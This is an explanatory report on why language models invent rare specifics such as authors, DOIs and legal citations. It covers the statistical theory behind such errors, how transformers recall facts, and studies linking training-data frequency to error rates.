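# Why language models invent low-frequency specifics, and whether internal signals detect it

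## Background: invented specifics and how models recall facts

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also state authors, dates, page numbers, legal citations and codes that have the right form but are false. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave several models the title and year of a published paper, asked who wrote it, and told them to return only names separated by commas. For a paper that hardly anyone has cited, the typical reply is a well-formed list of plausible researchers who did not write it. Because the instructions did not allow "I don't know", this result shows what the error looks like but not how often an assistant would make it without those instructions. The error also appears in real reference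 lists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes an entry from the computing education literature with a genuine title, the correct venue and entirely wrong authors.

The paper in such a question is an *entity*, a particular named thing such as a person, place, work or organisation. An *identifier* is an exact string that picks out one item, such as a DOI (digital object identifier, the permanent code a publisher registers for a paper), a court-case citation, a medical code or the name of a software package. A *low-frequency specific* is an exact detail, such as a name, date, number or identifier, that appears rarely or never in a model's training text. The title of a computer scientist's doctoral thesis would be one example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's thesis, and each gave a different title and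 year, all of them wrong.

A *fabrication* is a stated specific that matches nothing real or belongs to something else. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues fabricated references in papers from a leading AI conference. One of them has a valid preprint number that leads to a paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who clicks the link finds a real paper and may look no further. Checking a reference therefore requires confirming that its identifier belongs to the cited item, not just that the identifier exists.

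Such errors are more commonly called "hallucinations", but researchers also apply that word to faulty reasoning, summaries that depart from their source, and even hedged answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose reserving it for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. They then check whether the model answers correctly when the question is reworded without added hints. If any rewording works, the model had access to the knowledge but applied it inconsistently; otherwise, the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. This test also offers a workable definition of what it means for a model to "know" a fact, though the result depends on how many rewordings one tries.

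### Three kinds of rarity

The word "rare" covers three situations that studies often merge.

An entity can itself be rare. A paper with one citation appears in a handful of documents, so few documents list its authors, venue or DOI.

A famous entity can also have rare facts. Many documents mention James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, but few give its DOI. A model's training data may therefore include plenty of text about the paper but almost none that contains the DOI.

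Some strings cannot be inferred from anything else. This is separate from frequency, because a rare fact is sometimes easy to infer. The DOI of the Watson and Crick paper contains the journal's volume and page numbers, 171 and 737, so anyone who has those numbers and has seen similar DOIs can reconstruct it. The same journal's new DOIs contain a serial number instead, which cannot be inferred from the title, authors or date. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala call facts "arbitrary" when the training data cannot settle whether they are true. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI blog post on research by Kalai and colleagues, gives an everyday example. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, more photographs would not help, because nothing in the picture indicates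 the date.

When a string can't be derived from other information, a model without a search tool can only recall it or guess. If training didn't store the string together with its entity, the model has to produce something that looks like other strings of that type. Better reasoning can't recover the missing string. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of well-formed alternatives. A guessed birthday is right about one time in 365, while a guessed seven-digit sequence would be right one time in ten million if all sequences were equally likely.

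The three situations overlap (an obscure new paper has a DOI that is both rare and underivable), and researchers seldom separate them, partly because they are limited in what they can count. They would like to measure *pretraining frequency*, which is how often an entity or a fact appears in the text a model first learned from. For most commercial models that text is secret, so they use a *popularity proxy*, such as page views for a person or citations for a paper. Such a proxy ranks entities but gives little idea of how often any single fact about an entity appears. Researchers also don't agree on what counts as rare knowledge. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition in the literature they reviewed for *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and they treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient.

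### Why the format comes before the contents

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3.

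DOIs illustrate this effect. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computer science, registers its DOIs under the prefix 10.1145. Every citation of an ACM paper that includes a DOI pushes the model's parameters toward predicting that prefix. The digits after the prefix differ from paper to paper, and only documents that cite a particular paper carry information about its digits. Until the model has stored those digits, it gets the lowest penalty by spreading probability over the possibilities. For a wholly unpredictable digit, that means giving each of the ten values a probability of one tenth, for a penalty of 2.3. Badhe and colleagues describe this imbalance as dilution, in which the expected push from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs, and updates from more common text can overwrite it. They add that a generic continuation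 often earns a lower penalty than the true but rare one.

A model in this state can still write a DOI. It samples the digits one at a time from its spread of probabilities, so the result has the correct format but belongs to another paper or to none. The prefix can also be wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of AI survey papers, found the ACM prefix on papers that the ACM did not publish and attributed this to language models, although most of the references it flagged were real ones that PDF extraction had garbled.

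American court citations have the same structure. In "347 U.S. 483", 347 is the volume, "U.S." is the reporter (the series of printed decisions), and 483 is the page. Legal documents of every kind use this pattern of number, reporter, number, but only those that cite *Brown v. Board of Education* connect 347 and 483 with that case.

Models sometimes reproduce the format of a citation but leave placeholders where the details should be. Ansari's collection includes an author named "Firstname Lastname" and preprint numbers that end in a row of Xs. More often, models fill in a guess, and these guesses follow patterns. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that combine real surnames from the right field into teams that never wrote a paper together. The patterns are easier to see when models invent fictional experts. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski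 and Chung, 2026) traced one recurring pair, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, to Anthropic's Claude models.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and would arise even if the model didn't write word by word. OpenAI points out that pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false, so a model has to approximate the whole distribution from fluent sentences alone.

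### How a model recalls a fact

Guessing has an alternative, and researchers have a partial account of how it works inside a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, and this list is the token's *hidden state*. Each layer changes a hidden state by adding two updates:

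new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and in most language models only from earlier ones. The update from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, works on one token at a time.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They found that recall proceeds in roughly three steps.

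1. Early layers enrich the entity. At the last token of "Beats Music", MLP updates add information that training has associated with the name.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information forward to the last token of the prompt, where the prediction forms.
3. Late layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, and "Apple" becomes the likeliest next token.

This division follows the summary in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Geva and colleagues divide the process slightly differently. In their middle step, the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token. Attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention update) in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the attribute from the enriched entity, so transfer and extraction happen together.

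Support for this account comes from disabling parts of the computation. When Geva and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to the entity in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Cancelling early MLP updates reduced the share of entity-related words among the words they could read from the enriched token by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. They found that attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, so this is the main route but not the only one. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that some heads draw on the entity and the relation at once, so an answer can be the sum of several partial contributions.

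Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small by present standards, and kept only prompts that the models completed correctly. Applying their account to wrong answers therefore extends it beyond the cases they studied. Cheang and colleagues give two examples of such answers. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about any such person may still write "Portland". Enrichment adds little here, but the wording calls for a city, so the model supplies one. Given the same prompt about Barack Obama, a model may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The name is familiar and enrichment adds plenty, but the model extracts a city that training text strongly associates with Obama for reasons other than his birth.

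This report therefore distinguishes *entity familiarity*, an internal signal that the model recognises an entity, from *factual reliability*, which is whether its answer about that entity is correct. Low familiarity is a good reason to distrust the Brenda Johnston answer, but high familiarity is no evidence that the Obama answer is correct, or that a DOI the model gives for the Watson and Crick paper is the right one.

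### Reading and changing hidden states

Researchers often begin looking for such signals with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples, such as the names of real and made-up people. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple rule can extract, but not that the model uses it.

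A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction, called a *latent*, is active on few inputs, and people can often interpret it by reading the texts that activate it. Some latents respond to names that a model recognises.

*Steering* tests whether a direction in a model's hidden state influences its output. The experimenter adds the direction to the hidden state at a chosen strength while the model runs, then checks whether the output changes. One way to get a direction is to average the hidden states for familiar names and subtract the average for unfamiliar ones. Random directions of the same length are a useful control, because any sufficiently large change to the hidden state can disrupt a model.

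Papers usually grade detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a detector of fabrications scores three fabricated details at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct details at 0.5 and 0.3. The fabricated detail has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one fabricated and one correct detail, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

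A detector with a high AUROC may still not be good enough to act on, because AUROC doesn't account for how common fabrications are. If 100 out of 10,000 details are fabricated, a detector set to a threshold that catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of the correct details will raise 1,070 flags, 990 of them on correct details.

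## Theory: facts that appear once in training

A model that can't derive a detail has to recall it or guess. Kalai and Vempala worked out how often a well-trained model must guess wrong, under conditions that favour the model. They assume that every training document is true, states at most one fact and comes from a source that never changes. The model only has to write documents like the ones it trained on, with no prompt that could mislead it. The facts are arbitrary in the sense given above. Their example is a sentence recording what one person ate for lunch, where, when and why. They also assume that false candidates vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen candidate likelier to be true than another.

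The argument uses a statistical estimate that originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953. Suppose ten documents state one fact each, A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F, and we want to know how likely an eleventh is to state a new one. If we set aside one of the ten at random, its fact is missing from the other nine only if it is D, E or F, so the chance is three in ten. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next document states a fact absent from the sample. The estimate is very accurate for large samples.

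The theory also depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it gives probability *z* occur, on average, with probability *z* in the source. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because miscalibrated probabilities raise the training penalty.

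Now suppose the missing mass is 20%, so that a fifth of the source's future documents will state facts the model never saw. A model that only repeated its training documents would give those facts no probability at all, and would be badly calibrated. A calibrated model has to spend about a fifth of its output on unseen statements. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about a fifth of its output is false:

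share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Kalai and Vempala also describe an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It memorises every fact in the training data and generates random unseen statements at a rate equal to the share of facts seen once. It is nearly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than that share.

This algorithm perfectly reproduces the facts that appear once in its training data, and all its errors concern facts that never appear there. In the theorem, facts that appear once serve only to estimate how much is missing from the data. The theorem does not imply that a model will do worse on a fact that appears once than on one that appears a hundred times.

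### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues reworked the argument to cover both prompts and "I don't know" replies. They compare writing with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is in some sense easier. In their Is-It-Valid test, half of the statements come from the source and are therefore true, and the rest are chosen at random from plausible false statements.

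Any language model can take this test. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones, with |E| and |V| for their sizes. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Then

writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the statements the model accepts.

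The proof splits the judging error into two parts. Because the test is half true and half false, twice the error equals the share of falsehoods that the model accepts plus the share of the source's text that it rejects. Suppose these are 5% and 10%. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 5% of the model's output. The rejected statements make up 10% of the source's text, so they must also make up about 10% of the model's output, within δ. Hardly any of that 10% can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Therefore, at least about 15% of the model's output is false.

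If an arbitrary fact never appeared in training, even the best judge's error on it is close to one half, and nearly everything the model writes about such facts is false. The same inequality also applies to models that are too weak for a task, such as those that miscount the letters in a word.

### The bound with numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues state the result in terms of the *singleton rate*. A prompt, such as a request for one person's birthday, is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with a real answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model whose error rate satisfies

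error ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt allows. Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of them singletons:

| Term | What it accounts for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sr | Facts that the training data probably lacks | 0.2000 |
| 2/\|E\| | Two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") against 364 wrong dates | 0.0055 |
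| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Chance variation in a sample of N examples | 0.0146 |
| δ | Miscalibration | Near zero after pretraining |

The model must therefore give a false answer at least 18% of the time, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient, calibrated algorithm can keep the error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

The bound needs a lot of data. With a million examples the third term rises to 0.118, and with 10,000 it rises to 0.90, which leaves no bound. The error rate is also an average weighted by how often each prompt occurs in training, where questions about Einstein are common. People who mostly ask about obscure researchers will probably see a higher rate.

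Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down together would lower the model's training penalty, training would already have made that change. When neither change helps, δ is zero. Later training has other goals and can increase δ. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

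A model can also avoid the bound by having a large δ. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues for this reason reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

Giving up calibration isn't enough, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Suppose there are at most a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the innovation rate then falls on false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. More data doesn't help either, as long as the model keeps innovating and unseen falsehoods still far outnumber the facts. Kalai and Vempala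 needed an extra assumption to rule out more data as a solution, and Das and Srivastava don't. Without that assumption, though, converting their result back into missing mass divides the bound by one more than the number of facts, so with a million facts the bound is close to zero.

If no pattern separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, this result is almost true by definition. It is useful because a developer can measure innovation by searching the training data, and because it holds regardless of why the model produced text outside that data. The experimental support is limited. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected, but the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, which tests coherence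 more than truth.

### Why guessing survives later training

If a model can avoid these errors by abstaining, training after pretraining could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues' second argument is that this has only partly worked because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Abstaining is therefore never the best policy, even when the guess is a birthday with a one in 365 chance of being right.

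Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On such benchmarks, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains, although most users would be better off with the model that abstains. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an abstention may still score lower under its rubric than an answer that contains invented details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of this argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They propose scoring rules that penalise errors, which are discussed below with the trials of abstention.

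The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how strongly grading affects real models is less clear, because the 2025 paper relies on the survey of benchmarks and not on training runs with different grading. Grading also can't cause the uncertainty itself. It encourages a model to guess whenever it is unsure, whether the fact was missing from the training data, poorly stored or overshadowed by a more common one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it still gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

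### The problem of references

This theory poorly explains why models often invent references to publications (see the section on invented citations). Kalai and Vempala expected few references to appear exactly once in a large training set, because even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. The missing mass should therefore be small, and they concluded that there is no statistical reason why a model must invent references.

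Some of the discrepancy may come from what one counts. Kalai and Vempala reason about whole references, and mostly about titles. A CV may list a paper's title without its DOI, so the DOI can appear only once in the training data, or not at all, even when the title appears several times. Papers published after the developers collected the training data are missing too. Rare or missing DOIs could account for many invented ones, but wrong author lists are harder to explain this way, since a paper's authors appear beside its title almost everywhere.

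Kalai and Vempala's own suggestion is limited capacity: a model has many parameters, but they must store far more than references. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, turn this into a bound. Their model sees some facts and not others, stores what it saw in a fixed number of bits, and then answers questions that each have *k* equally likely answers. Its error rate is at least

share seen × D(bits per seen fact) + share unseen × (1 − 1/*k*)

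The second part is guessing. In the first part, D is the lowest error rate that any compression method can achieve with that many bits per fact. With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If the model has to fit 100 facts into the same 160 bits, it has 1.6 bits for each, and D is about 0.28. It will get at least 28 of the 100 wrong, although it saw them all. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on invented facts. Errors on facts the model had seen increased with the number of facts, and extra trainable capacity delayed the increase.

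This bound treats all facts alike, so it can't explain why models do worst on rare ones. The obvious candidate is the dilution described earlier. Storing a common fact lowers the training penalty in more places, so a model without room for every fact does better to drop the rare ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reviews work along these lines, including a finding that mixing random facts with more structured data can abruptly change how much capacity the facts get. If so, a model may fail to store a reference that appears ten times, even though that reference is not a singleton and adds nothing to the missing mass. I think this is the most natural repair to the theory, but it makes the prediction vague, because nobody knows how much capacity a commercial model devotes to references.

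*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a model with too little memory to store every fact does better to give some false statements high confidence than to forget some of the facts. In the paper's setup, the model estimates how likely each plausible statement is to be on a list of known facts. Every statement off the list counts as false, so the model has no unseen truths to guess at. When facts are sparse, the most efficient memory gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements zero confidence, but gives a fraction *q* of them the same confidence as the facts. With *b* bits per fact, *q* is 1/2^*b*.

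At ten bits per fact, *q* would be only about one in a thousand. But a seven-digit code has ten million possible values, so nearly 10,000 wrong codes would still look exactly as good as the right one.

No confidence threshold can remove those false codes without also removing the true ones. A memory of the same size could do far better if training had organised it differently. By Guo and Li's formula, giving up half of the facts could cut false acceptances from one in a thousand to about one in four million. Their limit applies to every accept-or-reject rule that uses the same stored information, which should include a probe of the model's hidden states.

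Guo and Li tested this on small transformers with random 15-letter strings, and on a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B with random 13-digit numbers and real ISBNs (book identifiers). In the fine-tuning runs, the models used memory within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The ISBNs took no less memory to store than the random numbers, although their format was familiar from pretraining. These models had to distinguish true statements from labelled falsehoods, whereas an assistant writes freely, so the result applies to invented citations only by analogy.

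### When a common association wins

The accounts so far concern facts that a model lacks or stores badly, but facts can also compete. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes factual errors to "low-probability truth" and "high-probability falsehood". In its example, a training corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue shoes. A model can do well by ignoring the brand and predicting "red" after "shoes are". In the paper's terms, the model stops learning the probability of a colour given the brand and learns only how common each colour is.

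A model that takes this shortcut always gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 and "blue" 1/1,001. Its average penalty is only about 0.008 per sentence, so learning the exception would lower it very little. With enough capacity and training, the lowest penalty still comes from learning both brands, so training doesn't have to end with the shortcut, even if it does in practice.

Liu and colleagues support the claim by looking at answers that a model ranks below its first choice. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure entities, the base version of Qwen3-4B answered 13% of the questions correctly, but the right answer was among its top 50 candidates for 32%. They take the difference as a sign that the model has some memory of these facts but ranks other answers higher. I'm less sure that it shows memory. When they asked what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, "Yungay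 Province", came 29th with a probability of about 10⁻³³. A model could produce that candidate by repeating the name in the question, without remembering the fact.

Their remedy is to make common wrong answers less likely while teaching the right ones. For each type of question, they collect the 20 answers the model produces most often. They pair each correct answer with five random wrong ones from this pool and train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They add the ordinary next-token objective because DPO alone can widen the gap by lowering the wrong answer's probability without raising the right one's. The full method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13% to 38%, compared with 30% for the next-token objective alone and 10% for DPO alone.

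The comparison with ordinary training suggests that suppressing common falsehoods helps. But Liu and colleagues trained on PopQA questions, so the gains show how well the method teaches those facts and provide little evidence about fabrication on other rare facts. The method may also reduce general ability. They report no noticeable decline, but the same model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 72% to 66%.

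Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, go further and argue that a common association can win even when the model has the right fact. In one of their examples, a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Training text links special relativity with Einstein so often that a model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not". They model this as a contest between two paths, each a pairing of a cue in the prompt with the task it suggests. The odds of the wrong answer over the right one are then roughly

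(frequency of wrong path / frequency of right path) × (strength of wrong path / strength of right path)

where strength is how reliably a path leads to its answer. The derivation assumes that, once the two candidates are on the table, the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between them. That is a lot to assume, because a model that made proper use of the decisive clue would violate it. Hu and colleagues accept that the result describes only cases where context has little pull.

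Their experiment is more persuasive than their theorem. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. They also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, chose the wrong scientist in 24% of cases, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across eight configurations of four models, that share of errors ranged from 36% to 80%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors. Many of these errors therefore occurred even though the model could produce the relevant facts when asked directly.

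It is unclear whether frequency causes these errors. Hu and colleagues found that, in every configuration, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For the same Claude setting, the error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not. If models simply favoured famous names, the opposite should be true. The researchers suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as a prize or an institution. That could be right, but they had no access to the training data and did not measure how often such links occur. Their questions also force a choice between two real people, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended fabrication.

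A model that lacks a fact and guesses among many possibilities will tend to give different answers when asked repeatedly, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. A model that follows a strong but wrong association should give the same wrong answer each time. A detector that measures disagreement between repeated answers could therefore catch the first kind of failure and miss the second.

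## Counting studies: rarity and error

The singleton bound does not show whether a model does worse on rarer facts. Testing this requires each fact's frequency, or a reasonable proxy for it.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, obtained such counts by studying models with public training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to database entries, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

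Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mentioned both entities. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy also increased with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

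The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. If that share also holds for rare questions, a question with a count of ten has about three documents that contain the answer.

Counting pairs still worked better than counting single entities. The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, also correlated with accuracy across all questions. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-entity counts no longer correlated with accuracy. Models do badly on these questions, which leaves less variation to explain, but the result suggests that the frequency of the fact matters more than the frequency of the entity, and that text about a person does little to help a model answer a question about their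 birthplace unless it also mentions the birthplace.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are simply harder by looking at human annotators, who were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows only that rare questions are easy to understand.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web pages. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On rare questions the two models differed little, because the first had already answered most of them wrongly. The experiment supports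 a causal link between document count and accuracy for common facts, but gives little evidence about smaller differences, such as three documents versus thirty. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which accounts for some of its drop in accuracy.

Finally, they estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. Among BLOOM models, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending this trend to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The models used to establish the trend differ in size by a factor of about 300, and the larger estimate is nearly six million times the size of the biggest one.

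### Page views as a substitute

Counting takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible when a developer keeps the training data secret. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views instead. They built the PopQA question set from 14,000 facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and tested ten models on it.

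The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a small one. The larger models' extra knowledge was mostly about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

Even those low scores may overstate what the models knew, because some answers can be guessed. Accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high and showed no trend with popularity. Mallen and colleagues explain that a model can often guess the country from the name, and that when a question has few possible answers, it can pick the most common one, such as red for a colour. Accuracy on questions about directors, where guessing rarely works, showed a clear trend with popularity. Two facts about the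 same entity can therefore have very different error rates, and page views don't capture that difference.

Page views also measure what people read rather than the text a model learns from. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts from five open corpora ranked trivia questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. For facts of that kind, a count in an open corpus is probably a good guide to the count in an undisclosed one. But they discarded questions with no relevant documents, and most of their questions had 100 to 100,000, far more than a DOI that appears in two documents.

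### What has changed since

The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters is no longer a good guide. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact *encoded* if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to the answer. A model *knows* the fact if it can usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without thinking first.

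Models had encoded popular and obscure facts at rates that differed by only a few percentage points, but their recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. When models could think before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For the facts tested, rarity seems to hinder recall more often than it prevents encoding.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The passages, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The more important limit is that the facts come from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to include all of Wikipedia in their training data, so the model has probably been trained on even the pages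 that few people visit. Results for such pages don't carry over to a fact that appears once on an obscure website. Badhe and colleagues, reviewing the field in the same month, describe failures on rare knowledge as persistent even though average performance has improved.

### Author lists and citation counts

Academic papers vary more in rarity than trivia does. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 produced 100 computer science references. Their accuracy correlated strongly with the papers' citation counts, and the model reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. But the sample contains only references the model came up with itself.

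Zhong and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing the papers first. They drew ten million records at random from the Open Academic Graph, a 2019 database, and added citation counts from September 2025. Filtering left 1.92 million English-language papers from journals and conferences. The median paper has seven citations, and 37% have two or fewer. They sampled up to 100 papers from each of 13 citation ranges in each of eight fields, 9,108 papers in all. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of them a leading model today, who wrote each paper.

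Their error measure compares the model's list of names with the true one:

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

M is the number of names on both lists, H is the number that only the model gave, and U is the number of true authors it left out. Suppose a paper has four authors and the model gives five names, two of them correct. Then M is 2, H is 3 and U is 2, so the error is 5/7, or 0.71. Because this measure combines invented and missing names, Zhong and colleagues also calculated the share of the model's names that were invented, H / (M + H), which is 0.6 in this example. The two measures followed almost the same curve.

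The error exceeded 0.98 for all three models on papers with at most two citations, and fell to 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude on papers with more than 4,096 citations. The table gives the invented share, averaged over the three models, for five of the 13 citation ranges, and two checks on whether citations reflect how often a paper appears online.

| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Invented share of names | Median Google hits | Mean matches in an open training corpus |
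|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 0.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 0.95 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 65–128 | 6.4% | 0.90 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 0.70 | 6.5 | 34 |
| 4,097+ | 0.01% | 0.24 | 182 | 661 |

The improvement comes mainly at high citation counts. About 96% of the papers have 128 citations or fewer, and in that range roughly 90% or more of the names were wrong.

After Zhong and colleagues controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, the odds of error still fell by 34–36% with each doubling of citations. Odds are the chance of error divided by the chance of no error, so an error rate of 0.975 means odds of 39 to 1. At 34% per doubling, going from 8 citations to roughly 1,000 (seven doublings) would cut those odds to about 2.1 to 1, an error rate of 0.68.

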